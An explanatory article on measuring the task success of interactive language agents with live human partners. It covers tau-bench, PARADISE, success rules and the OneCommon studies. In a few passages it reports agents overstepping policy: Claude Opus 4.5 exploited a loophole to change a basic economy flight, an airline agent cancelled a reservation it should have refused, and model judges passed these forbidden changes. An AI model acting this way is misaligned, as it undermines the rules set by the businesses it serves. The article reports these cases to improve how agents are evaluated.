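# Human evaluation of interactive language agents: measuring task success with live partners

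## What is a live human evaluation, and what are its alternatives?

An interactive language agent is a program that converses with someone in ordinary language to complete a task, such as booking a trip or managing an order. Most current agents run on a large language model (a program trained to continue text) and can use tools, which are functions that look up or change records. Whoever talks with the agent during the task is its *partner*. In a *live human evaluation*, people act as partners in real time, and researchers record whether each conversation reached its goal. The *success rate* is the share of conversations that did.

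*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 165 customer-service tasks that later studies have reused heavily. In one task, a fictional customer named Mei Davis has received a water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair in one order. She wants to return the bottle and exchange the other two for the cheapest versions, but the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she has to choose, she will take whichever saves her more, and she wants to hear both amounts. The agent has the shop's rules and can search its database, but it isn't told what she wants. It has to identify her, recognize that the rules forbid doing both, tell her that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and then return the bottle and change nothing else. Her goal, the rules and the database make up the task, and a conversation is one attempt at it.

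### Four ways to test the agent

| Kind of test | Who writes the customer's next line | What gets a score | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus evaluation | A past customer, in a recording | Each reply, against a human clerk's | Recordings, once |
| Self-play | A copy of the agent | The outcome | Computing time |
| Simulated user | A program built to play the customer | The outcome | Computing time, plus work on the customer's instructions |
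| Live human evaluation | A person answering the agent | The outcome, and often the person's opinion | People's time, again for each new agent |

*Corpus evaluation* uses recorded conversations between people, such as shop clerks and customers. Software gives the agent a conversation up to one of the clerk's turns, then compares the agent's reply with the clerk's, for instance by counting shared words or by computing how probable the agent's model made the clerk's actual words. It then moves to the next recorded turn, whatever the agent said. If the agent asks for a postcode where the clerk asked for an order number, the recorded customer still gives the order number, so the agent never carries out a task with the customer. As *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) points out, a single utterance and its reply rarely show whether a task has been solved.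 Corpus evaluation is fast, however. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) got scores of this kind automatically while its agents were still training, though the scores predicted live results poorly.

In *self-play*, the agent talks to a copy of itself. One copy gets the rules and tools, the other gets Mei Davis's wishes, and they take turns until the customer's side ends the conversation. The agent's replies now affect what happens next, and evaluators can check the final state of the order. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran GPT-4o on both sides five times per task to sort τ-bench tasks by difficulty. The worry is that the two copies share habits, so one may easily understand an ambiguous phrase from the other that no actual customer would find clear.

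A *simulated user* is a program, now usually a language model, that plays the human partner. (If the same model is also the agent, the test is a form of self-play.) In τ-bench, the model improvises Mei Davis's side of the conversation from a paragraph, hidden from the agent, about who she is and what she wants. The simulated user cannot see the agent's use of tools. When the conversation ends, software compares the shop's database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. Yao and colleagues put the cost of a retail conversation at 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the customer, at 2024 rates. The human labour went into preparing the instructions, which they revised by hand between trial runs until each allowed only one outcome.

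In a live evaluation, a person takes the simulated customer's place. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes converting such a task for people by keeping every goal and constraint on which success depends and dropping the instructions about mood, since people bring their own. Each chat took about five minutes and 10 to 30 turns, and a session lasted most of an hour. The DeepMind team needed about 2,200 five-minute episodes, or roughly 180 hours of conversation, to score each agent. A new version of the agent needs new conversations, because in the old ones people were responding to the previous version.

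### Taking part and rating

In a human evaluation, a person either talks with the agent, and so shapes the conversation, or reads a finished transcript and rates it. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) calls these "direct" and "indirect" evaluation, and describes the indirect kind as using transcripts of an agent talking to a simulated user. A study can therefore report a human evaluation even though no person spoke to the agent. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) likewise does not count only reading a model's output as interacting with it.

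Programs can also do both jobs. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates the simulated user that produces the customer's lines from the one that fills in a satisfaction survey afterwards, since a model might be tolerable at one job and bad at the other.

Rating transcripts is cheap. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) paid £3.75 for ten transcripts, about 23 minutes' work. How reliable the ratings are depends on the question. With about five raters on each of 200 conversations about films, they estimated what share of the variation in the average ratings came from differences between the conversations rather than from the raters. The share was 0.69 for both satisfaction and recommendation accuracy, but 0.47 for rapport. For a single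 rater, it was at most 0.30 on any question.

Those figures describe agreement among outsiders. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) tested whether outsiders agree with the person who was in the conversation. Participants rated their own conversations with four chatbots, and outside readers then rated the same conversations. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Average ratings for each chatbot correlated at 0.97, so readers could still tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The conversations were all sympathetic small talk with no task to complete, so the low figure may not apply to judgments of task success, such as whether a bottle went back to the shop.

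Rating works better when the outcome is visible. The DeepMind team worked with agents that follow spoken or typed instructions in a virtual house. They replayed the start of a recorded interaction between two people, let the agent take over from one of them, and had annotators mark the video as success or failure. This took less than a sixth of the human hours that live testing did and ranked the agents in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.81). However, the other player stood idle after the takeover, so the method can't be used for tasks that need an answer from the partner, such as Mei Davis's, which needs several.

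### Why success belongs to the pair

Let *p*(*a*, *h*, *t*) be the probability that agent *a* and partner *h* succeed at task *t*. A study takes partners from a group and tasks from a set, and its success rate estimates the average of *p* over both. Every term in that average depends on the partner and the task as well as the agent. Lee and colleagues likewise call interactive evaluation "a function of the user and the system".

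The mix of customers can change which agent ranks higher, as well as each agent's success rate. Suppose agent A succeeds with 80% of customers who volunteer every detail and 40% of customers who answer in fragments, while agent B succeeds with 65% of both groups. A leads by 15 points among talkative customers, but in an even mix it succeeds with only 60% and falls behind B. A is the better agent for a shop only if more than five in eight of its customers are talkative.

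People and simulated users can behave differently on the same task. In one τ-bench task that Zhou and colleagues reproduce, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only those, and later could not say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. A simulated user with the same instructions wrote full, polite sentences and finished in three. Over all 165 tasks, the same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

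Human partners also differ from one another. Seshadri and colleagues kept one agent fixed and gave participants in the United States tasks from a set of 18. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. In a sample of failed conversations with people, they traced 62.2% of the failures to the customer, 24.5% to the agent and most of the rest to both. The failures traced to customers should still count in the agent's results, because customers ordinarily make mistakes such as misreading their own orders, and a better agent might have caught them.

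*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) reports an extreme case. Two players trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) completed a coordination task in all ten episodes. Two players run by language models completed it in six, and a pair with one player of each kind completed it in none. Ten episodes is a very small sample, but chance does not explain a drop from ten to zero. A reader who saw only the first result would have badly misjudged how the reinforcement-learning player does with a different kind of partner.

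The partner's effect on success varies a good deal. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), changing only the model behind the simulated user raised success from 26.7% to 40.0% of 60 tasks. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a similar change made little difference, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points across simulated users. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) reports similar pass rates with simulated partners and with three human participants. Presumably the partner matters more when they have more of the necessary information, and less when they only have to carry out clear instructions.

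Partners also adjust to the agent they are working with. The DeepMind team noticed that people gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, which makes those agents look better than they are. Letting people choose their own requests therefore makes a test more natural but the comparison between agents less fair.

### From telephone lines to tools

In the early 1990s, researchers commonly tested spoken dialogue systems by comparing each reply with a key of acceptable answers. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues objected in *PARADISE* that such a key fits only one way of conducting the conversation. They considered two train-timetable agents that could both find the caller an evening train from Torino to Milano. One confirmed every city with a yes-or-no question, while the other included its guess in the next question. They proposed scoring what the agent and caller had established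 by the end, and counting length and misunderstandings against the agent separately. Large live tests followed in Communicator, a travel-planning programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *2000 Communicator Evaluation* (Walker, Aberdeen and Sanders, 2002) describes a test in which each caller was supposed to phone nine systems, in an order balanced across callers, which produced 662 calls. The next year, eight systems were open by telephone for six months, and each caller used only one. *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, by Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, reports that 694 of the 1,242 calls concerned real trips.

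Crowdsourcing websites later let researchers hire partners by the hour. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes workers who converse with a system about a set task so that researchers can compute its completion rate. Games such as bargaining over a price suited this well, since a stranger can learn the rules in minutes and the outcome determines the score. Simulated users were still cheaper than people. In 2024, τ-bench used a language model to play the customer and gave the agent a working database to change. Its successor τ²-bench, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, adds technical-support tasks where the user also operates tools. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues ran all of the original τ-bench tasks with 451 human participants instead of simulated users.

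### What to ask of a reported success rate

The questions below apply to any success rate. The answers are for the 63.6% that Zhou and colleagues found with people.

- Could the agent's words change what its partner said next? Yes. Participants typed their own replies in a live chat.
- Who were the partners, and did they care about the goal? They were adults in the United States, recruited through the paid-research platform Prolific and playing a customer from a written description. Nobody had a real parcel to return.
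- What counted as success, and who decided? Software did, by a rule fixed in advance. Participants often saw it differently, and judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the rule to be successes.
- Which conversations entered the count? Only those that passed a quality check by a language model, which looked at whether the participant had played the part and answered the survey with care.
- What is the number compared with? The same agent on the same tasks with 31 simulated users. No second agent met human partners, so the figure cannot show which of two agents serves people better.
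- How far could it move by chance? There were 495 conversations. If they were independent, the rate would be good to about four points either way. But three conversations share each task, so the uncertainty about how the agent would do on new tasks is larger than that.

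## What counts as task success, and who decides?

A success rate depends on the rule used to classify conversations as successes or failures. Researchers should set that rule before the first session, and the task largely determines what kind of rule they can use.

Some games need no judge because their rules determine success. In OneCommon, two players see overlapping parts of a field of dots, chat about them, and each pick one. They succeed if they pick the same dot, regardless of what they said in the chat. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a comparable rule for a puzzle. One player sees a target pattern and tells the other, who has 24 pieces, which four to place and where. Only an exact match counts, so three correct pieces out of four score the same as none.

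Booking tasks usually have several good answers, and the scoring rules for MultiWOZ accept any of them. MultiWOZ is a 2018 collection of about 10,000 conversations in which people arrange hotels, restaurants and trains around Cambridge, England. Suppose a customer wants a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre, and its phone number. The agent passes the *inform* test if the restaurant it offers is cheap, Italian and central. It passes the *success* test if it also supplies the phone number. Where the task includes a booking, evaluators can also compute a *match* rate, the share of bookings that fit the customer's constraints. But researchers often compute these scores on recorded conversations in which placeholders replace names and numbers, so the agent gets credit for giving a phone number even if the number would have been wrong.

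τ-bench is stricter, because each task has one correct final database. The score, or reward, is a product of two parts that are each 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

In the Mei Davis task, an agent that rounds the savings to $54 and $42 fails because the software searches for the exact amounts. The software also passes an agent that returns the bottle without asking her to confirm, although the shop's rules require confirmation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and say a reward of 1 may be "necessary but not sufficient" for success.

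Other tasks allow a graded score. In the game GuessWhich, a person questions an agent that knows the secret picture, then guesses from a pool of pictures until they find it. The score is the number of guesses. With 20 pictures, random guessing takes 10.5 guesses on average, so an average of seven would show that the conversation helped, even if few people guessed correctly the first time.

A shop may also want to know whether the agent succeeds every time. Yao and colleagues ran each task repeatedly and estimated pass^k, the probability that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is

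$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a success rate of 75%, but its pass^2 is 54% because both attempts succeed in only 15 of the 28 pairs. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail attempts but had a pass^8 of only about 25%. With live partners, repeating a task usually means bringing in different people, so a score like pass^8 would also reflect differences among customers.

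### PARADISE

None of these rules measures how hard the partner had to work. PARADISE, the 1997 framework for spoken agents, was an attempt to combine success and effort in a single score.

Walker and colleagues describe a task as a list of items that the agent and caller must communicate to each other. For a train enquiry, these are the departure city, the arrival city, the time of day (morning or evening), and the departure time. After each call, evaluators compare the values from the conversation with the correct ones and enter the results in a *confusion matrix*. The table below shows the departure cities for 100 calls to an agent A. The data are invented, though loosely based on a real comparison.

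| City recorded in the call | Milano was correct | Roma was correct | Torino was correct | Trento was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milano | 22 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Roma | 0 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Torino | 4 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Trento | 1 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Mixed up with the arrival city | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 25 | 15 |

The agent got 78 cities right. Some of those could have been luck, and the *kappa* statistic corrects for that:

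$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

*P(A)* is the share of correct values, here 0.78. *P(E)* is the share expected by chance, which Walker and colleagues estimate by squaring how often each value is the correct one and adding the squares: 0.30² + 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.265. Kappa is then (0.78 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265) = 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The same agent got morning or evening right in 85 calls out of 100. Chance alone would give 50, so kappa is again 0.70 despite the higher share of correct values.

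The framework then subtracts the costs of the conversation:

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Each *c* is a cost, such as the number of turns or the number of utterances spent repairing a misunderstanding. The function 𝒩 puts the measures on one scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Callers fill in a satisfaction survey, and a linear regression finds the weights α and *w* that best predict their answers.

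In a second invented example, eight people call agent A, which confirms everything, and eight call agent B, which doesn't. Agent A gets every item right in six calls and B in four. But A's calls contain 27 repair utterances on average and B's about 10, and callers give A an average satisfaction of 2.0 and B 3.5. In the regression, kappa has a weight of 0.40 and repairs 0.78. Call length drops out of the regression because the long calls are mostly the ones with many repairs. Agent A's kappa is 0.24 standard deviations above the overall average and its repair count is 0.69 above, so its performance is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44. Agent B's is +0.44. With 16 callers, the difference could still be due to chance (p < 0.07).

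B ranks higher even though half of its callers got something wrong. The ranking is defensible if the aim is to predict satisfaction, but I would not call it a measure of task success, because the weights reflect what callers think as they hang up, before any of them has tried to catch the train.

The weights also do not transfer well between systems, and Walker and colleagues warned against applying them to other agents or tasks without checking. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests in which a formula fitted on one system predicted satisfaction much better for the telephone system TOOT than for another called ANNIE. In those tests, the framework also could not distinguish between groups of users.

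A recent refit gave quite different weights. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, asked programmers to use GitHub Copilot to check whether a medical-records program met US health-privacy law. They started with 21 possible predictors of satisfaction and kept three. Satisfaction was lower with longer replies and more exchanges of data, and higher when the agent took the initiative. The number of data exchanges had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of turns, so conversation length mattered here. Task success was the last predictor removed, at p = 0.134, but 32 conversations are too few to show that correct answers make no difference to satisfaction.

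### When the partner and the rule disagree

*Perceived success* is the partner's own answer to whether the goal was reached. Zhou and colleagues asked for it after every τ-bench conversation, with five options from two kinds of "no" to "fully". The software had given a reward of 1 to about 315 of the 495 conversations and 0 to about 180. Participants called 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and they called 33% of those with a reward of 1 failed or only partly successful.

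By participants' verdicts, the agent's success rate would be about 68%, close to the software's 63.6%. Yet the two verdicts conflict in about 230 conversations, almost half of the total. Participants were no more likely to report success in conversations the software counted as successes than in those it counted as failures. Similar success rates are therefore poor evidence that two rules measure the same thing.

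Some conflicts between the survey and the reward come from correct refusals. The survey let customers answer "No" and give as the reason a policy that the agent had clearly explained, and 81% of the conversations with this answer had a reward of 1. Both verdicts are right in these cases, because the customer didn't get what they wanted but the agent did its job. To credit the agent, a study should count these conversations as successes and separately report how many customers reached their original goal.

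An agent can also make the opposite mistake and grant a request that the rules forbid. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an airline agent that cancels a reservation it should have refused to cancel. The conversation ends politely, but the database is wrong. Although Im's customers were simulated, a real one would presumably have left happy too. The reward of 0 is still correct because the cancellation broke the rules.

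Partners also miss plain errors. In the study by Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues, one requirement was that the program have procedures for creating passwords. The agent pointed to the code for *resetting* passwords, and the participant strongly agreed with its answer. Such agreement was common. Participants agreed with the agent 91–94% of the time, but when its answers were compared with two experts' verdicts, its F1 score (which combines missed answers and false ones, with 1 as perfect) was 0.38 for whether a requirement was met and 0.20 for where in the code it was met. The participants were programmers with access to the code, and a customer who asks an airline what its rules allow has even less to check the answer against.

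In other cases the rule is at fault. Under τ-bench's airline policy, passengers can't change a basic economy flight, but they can change cabin, and other cabins allow flight changes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the passenger first and then changed the flight. According to the model card, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, this lowered its score because the benchmark's expected outcome was a refusal. The behaviour stopped when the policy included an explicit statement that it was meant to prevent any way of changing a basic economy flight.

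Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, looked for such gaps in the policy text of τ²-bench and found that they affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Leaving those seven out raised GPT-5's success rate from 60.0% to 64.5%, and two weaker models' rates by less than a point each. The flaw therefore does more than add noise, since it narrowed GPT-5's lead over one of the other models from 16.2 points to 12.5. Cao found no affected task among the 114 retail ones. The retail policy has gaps too, but the shop's software rejects the actions that would exploit them. The next version, τ³-bench, revised all seven airline tasks without changing the policy, and two of them ended up with opposite answers to the upgrade question, which a sentence in the policy would have settled for both.

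Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. Princeton's benchmark page for the original airline tasks reports known problems in 24 of the 50, including incorrect answer keys and ambiguous descriptions. That count is broader than Cao's, which covers only gaps in the policy. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 tasks from four tool-use benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks (18.5%).

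Zhou and colleagues did not have experts rejudge the conversations, but Im's data allow a rough estimate of how often the rule was wrong when it conflicted with participants. Two annotators read 120 of Im's 2,160 conversations, on τ²-bench tasks, without seeing any automatic score. Weighted to the full set, their judgments imply that the software wrongly failed 11.2% of conversations and wrongly passed 7.0%. It failed 46.6% overall, so about a quarter of its failures were mistaken. If the same share were mistaken in Zhou and colleagues' data, the rule's errors would explain only about a third of the failures that participants called successes, and most of the rest would be agent errors that participants didn't notice. The rule's share may well be larger, because their agent was stronger than Im's and a stronger agent makes fewer real mistakes.

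Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. When Im's model judge read each transcript twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it passed 92.3% of the conversations that the software had marked as failures. Judged by the annotators' verdicts, it wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations. It also passed all 11 of the annotated cases in which the agent had made a forbidden change, even though it had been given the policy document. A stronger model passed six of them. Model judges can also be unstable. Vaghasiya and colleagues scored one setup 23 times on LiveMCPBench, which uses a model judge, and got results from 57.9% to 76.8%.

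A better remedy is to have people who know the rules read the conversations where the partner and the software disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree, since both can be wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed about 11 minutes per task. At that pace, reading all of the roughly 230 conflicts in Zhou and colleagues' study would take about 41 hours. Expert readers can also disagree with each other. Im and a second annotator agreed fairly well on whether the agent had handled the request correctly (a kappa of 0.69), but much less on whether it had followed the policy, where kappa was 0.31 even after they met to align their criteria.

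### Which conversations to count

A success rate also needs a denominator, and in live studies a surprising number of conversations never reach an outcome. People close the window, run out of time, or keep talking without ever making a choice. Suppose two agents each start 200 conversations:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations started | 200 | 200 |
| Conversations that reached an outcome | 160 | 120 |
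| Successes | 104 | 90 |
| Success rate among finished conversations | 65% | 75% |
| Success rate among all conversations | 52% | 45% |

B looks better if the researchers drop unfinished conversations, and worse if they count them as failures. Dropping them is hard to justify because people tend to leave when things are going badly, so the customers who stay with B are the ones it was serving well. Counting every conversation that began is the safer default. I would make an exception only for causes the agent could not have influenced, such as a server failure or a participant who never typed anything, and would still report how many there were for each agent. Where the cause is unknown, the researchers can report a range, counting the unfinished conversations first as failures and then as successes. If this applies to all of them, A's rate lies between 52% and 72% and B's between 45% and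 85%, so either agent could be the better one.

A time limit also changes the success rate. Suppose an agent would succeed in 80 of 100 conversations, but 20 of those successes would take more than ten minutes. Under a ten-minute limit, it scores 60%. If all the failures ended within the limit and the researchers drop the conversations that timed out, it scores 60 out of 80, or 75%. Because the same agent can score 80%, 60% or 75%, researchers should report the time limit with the success rate and explain how they treated conversations that reached it.

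Quality checks remove conversations too. Zhou and colleagues tested their language-model check on 51 sessions that one of them had labelled by hand. It rejected six of the 40 good sessions and accepted two of the 11 bad ones. The check used the whole conversation and the survey answers, so a session's outcome may have affected whether it was counted. A check limited to what participants did before the outcome was known would avoid this. As a similar precaution, Im set the denominators of his measures by task before seeing how any conversation ended.

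Interpreting a success rate also requires knowing how often one would succeed without trying. If two players each see seven dots, five of which they share, and both choose at random, they pick the same one with probability 5/49, or about 10%. In customer service this rate can be much higher. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used τ-bench to test an agent that ends every conversation at once and does nothing. It succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones, because the correct response in many airline tasks is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, as doing nothing does. By comparison, GPT-4o scored about 35% on the airline tasks in the original τ-bench results.

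The kappa formula can correct for this floor. A do-nothing agent succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that succeeds on 50% has covered (0.50 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or 19%, of the distance from doing nothing to a perfect score. Over all 165 tasks, the do-nothing agent would succeed on about 16%, so the 63.6% success rate that Zhou and colleagues found with people covers about 57% of the distance. A better fix is to count a refusal as a success only if the agent told the customer about it.

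### Adding ratings and effort

If partners are unreliable judges of success, their opinions may still say something about the quality of the conversation. How well they do so depends on the way researchers ask. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five methods on chatbots that made small talk. They set one chatbot, BlenderBot, against three variants that they expected to be worse, and looked at how often each method favoured it. A higher figure means a more sensitive method. These are the results for the question of which chatbot people would prefer for a long conversation:

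| Method | Against a version with shorter replies | Against a much smaller model | Against a version not trained on dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Compare two finished chats with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Compare two finished self-play chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Rate one chatbot's replies at each turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rate one chatbot at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

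No method was best at detecting every difference. A difference in length is obvious when raters see two chatbots side by side, while a nonsensical reply is most obvious to someone still in the conversation. The small differences in the middle column are hard to detect by any method. A study that finds "no difference in ratings" may therefore have used the wrong method for detecting the difference.

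The method that did best against the untrained version does not suit a study of task success. At each turn, the conversation continues from the reply the participant prefers, so it mixes two agents and its outcome can't be attributed to either. For agents with a task, that leaves rating one agent at a time or comparing whole conversations. Smith and colleagues found that ratings of single chatbots depended heavily on the day they were collected, probably because different workers were online, so they tested all the chatbots at the same time. The final rating also followed the ratings of later turns more closely than those of earlier ones, so a good ending may make up for a bad start.

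Ratings can't replace a record of the outcome. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants rated efficiency, smoothness and overall performance nearly the same for conversations with a reward of 1 as for those with a reward of 0. Ratings are still worth collecting when customers can choose whether to use the agent again, or when the right outcome is a refusal and evaluators want to know how well the agent explained it.

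Measuring effort is most useful when success rates are close. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle study, 40 people each worked with GPT-4.1 on a series of four puzzles. When the player giving instructions could see the other's board, people in that role used fewer words as the series went on, while the success rate stayed about the same. The success rate alone would not have shown that the work was getting easier for them.

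But a drop in turns or words is an improvement only if the success rate does not fall. When GPT-4.1 gave the instructions and could not see the board, it also used fewer words over time, apparently because it did less to check that it and its partner understood each other. Pairs without a shared view got fewer puzzles right overall and used about as many words as the others. Average turns or words should also cover every conversation in the denominator, because an agent that drives away its most difficult customers will have short conversations too.

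## What does a complete study look like, from recruitment to result?

Two research groups have tested agents with live partners on OneCommon, a game in which two players try to pick the same dot. In 2023, the second group tested its own agent and the one the first group had published in 2021, so the 2021 agent was tested with two different sets of people. Both agents have since been superseded, and their success rates are useful here only as examples of method. The newest result on the game appears to come from Iseno and Higashinaka's *Comparative Analysis of Common Ground Representations in Dialogue Systems* (2024), which had GPT-4 play with a copy of itself instead of with people, for 30 games under each of several prompts. GPT-4 succeeded in 12 of its 30 games with a plain prompt and in 18 when it also kept a list of what it was certain its partner knew.

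### The game

*A Natural Language Corpus of Common Grounding under Continuous and Partially-Observable Context* (Udagawa and Aizawa, 2019) introduces OneCommon, a task designed to make it hard for two players to be sure they are talking about the same thing. A board holds eight to ten dots that vary in position, size and shade of grey. Each player sees seven of them through a circular window. The two windows are offset, so four, five or six dots appear in both, and neither player knows which ones. The players take turns writing messages until each has selected a dot. Players can't write after selecting, and each learns when the other has selected a dot but not which one.

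Dots are hard to describe because how they look depends on what else is in view. A dot that looks dark among pale ones may look pale to a partner whose other dots are nearly black. Boards with fewer shared dots are also harder. Human pairs in Udagawa and Aizawa's collection succeeded in 87% of games with six shared dots, 77% with five and 66% with four.

With four shared dots, two players choosing at random would pick the same dot about 8% of the time. The actual baseline without conversation is probably a little higher because people tend to choose conspicuous dots. A program given a player's seven dots but none of the conversation could predict the player's choice 32% of the time, compared with 14% for a random guess.

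Udagawa and Aizawa collected 6,760 games between workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They reviewed all the work by hand, rejected games in which workers had clearly ignored the instructions, and sent workers advice on how to play better. Later researchers used these recordings to train and score agents.

### Testing the agents without people

The 2021 agent comes from *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue* (Fried, Chiu and Klein, 2021). The agent finds the phrases in its partner's message that describe dots, works out which of its own seven dots each phrase fits, and updates a record of the dots mentioned so far. Then it picks some dots to talk about, drafts 100 possible wordings, and sends the one that its own interpreting component would most reliably match to the intended dots.

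Fried and colleagues rebuilt the older agent in the comparison, which Udagawa and Aizawa had published in 2020. The rebuilt version did better than the original on every test. This made the comparison fairer, since a carelessly rebuilt old agent can make a new one look better than it is.

The first test was a corpus evaluation. Each agent read a recorded game from one player's side and predicted which dot that player finally selected. The old agent was right 69.3% of the time and the new one 83.3%. Human annotators averaged 90.8% on the same task. All the games in this test had succeeded, which makes the prediction easier. When the sample included failed games, the annotators' accuracy fell to 82.5%.

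The second test was self-play on 3,000 boards, with 1,000 at each level of difficulty. The new agent succeeded more often at every level, and its lead was largest on the boards with four shared dots, where success rose from 50.7% to 62.4%. Fried and colleagues also tested partial versions of their agent, to see which components helped:

| Version | Correct predictions of the final choice (corpus) | Self-play success, four shared dots |
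|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 69.3% | 50.7% |
| New agent, judging each dot separately and with no record of dots mentioned | 71.6% | 42.3% |
| The same, but also judging how dots relate to each other | 70.9% | 52.6% |
| The same, with the record of dots mentioned | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| The same, choosing its wording for the listener | 83.3% | 62.4% |

The version in the second row did at least as well as the old agent on the corpus, and it was clearly better at working out which dots a phrase described (44.3% exactly right, against 35.0%). But its success rate in self-play was eight points lower. If the researchers had relied on the corpus scores, they would have preferred this version even though it played worse.

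The feature in the last row, choosing the wording, changes only what the agent writes, so it cannot affect a corpus score that depends on reading. It added about four points in self-play, but self-play favors this feature because the agent picks the wording that its own interpreting component understands best, and its partner has the same component. The live test used only the final version, so it cannot show whether this feature helped the human partners.

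### The live test

Fried and colleagues recruited workers with certain qualifications on Mechanical Turk and showed them a tutorial. The software paired each worker at random with the new agent, the old agent or another worker. Every game used a board from the same set of 100, each with four shared dots. Random pairing keeps day-to-day differences among workers, like those Smith and colleagues noticed, from being mistaken for differences between the agents.

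Workers earned $0.30 per game, plus a $0.15 bonus if they won. The bonus gave them a reason to try, because someone on a flat rate per game earns most by picking a dot immediately and moving on. Fried and colleagues also blocked selections during the first minute, as Udagawa and Aizawa had done.

Fried and colleagues collected 718 completed games. Workers succeeded in 30.6% of games with the old agent, 46.0% with the new one and 45.0% with each other. The new agent's gain over the old one is 15.4 percentage points, or 50% relative to the old agent's rate. The paper's abstract gives the 50% figure but neither agent's success rate, so someone who reads only the abstract cannot tell that the new agent still failed in more than half of its games.

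One of those failures came from a small misunderstanding. The agent mentioned a large black dot with a small light one above it. The worker described a large grey dot surrounded by three smaller ones, which the agent said it didn't have. The worker then offered a medium-sized light grey dot near the middle. The agent agreed and proposed picking "the larger one", although the worker had just described only one dot, and the two selected different dots.

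Two design choices limit these results. The success rates include only completed games, so an agent's score does not drop when a worker gives up on it because it is confusing. The earlier tests also averaged results over ten trained copies of each agent, while the test with people used only one copy of each. In self-play, success rates typically differed by about two points between copies, so using one copy probably had little effect on the 15-point gap.

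Although Udagawa and Aizawa had removed about 1% of their games, Fried and colleagues did not remove any completed games after reading them. They were concerned that judging afterwards which workers had played properly could favour one of the agents. This precaution is sensible because a worker who gets nonsense from an agent may start to write nonsense back, and deleting that game would remove one of the agent's failures.

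Both agents did much worse with people than in self-play. The old agent's success rate fell by 20 points and the new one's by 16. At least part of this drop may come from who the partners were rather than from the agents' trouble with human language, because pairs of workers also did badly. They succeeded 45.0% of the time, nearly 21 points below the rate for human pairs on equally hard boards in the corpus. Nobody tested the agents with players like those in the corpus, so the size of this effect is unknown.

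### Sorting partners by skill

The players in the corpus did better largely because Udagawa and Aizawa had coached them, sending individual workers tips such as to ask more clarification questions. Fried and colleagues decided against coaching because it is laborious and hard for another group to replicate. Instead, they tried to estimate what would have happened with better players by leaving out the weaker ones.

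The researchers gave each worker a skill score, the share of games the worker had won across all partners. They then recalculated the success rates using only workers above a minimum score, and repeated this with progressively higher minimums. All the rates rose. The new agent stayed ahead of the old one until the only workers left were those who had never lost with either agent, and the difference was statistically significant up to the 68th percentile of skill.

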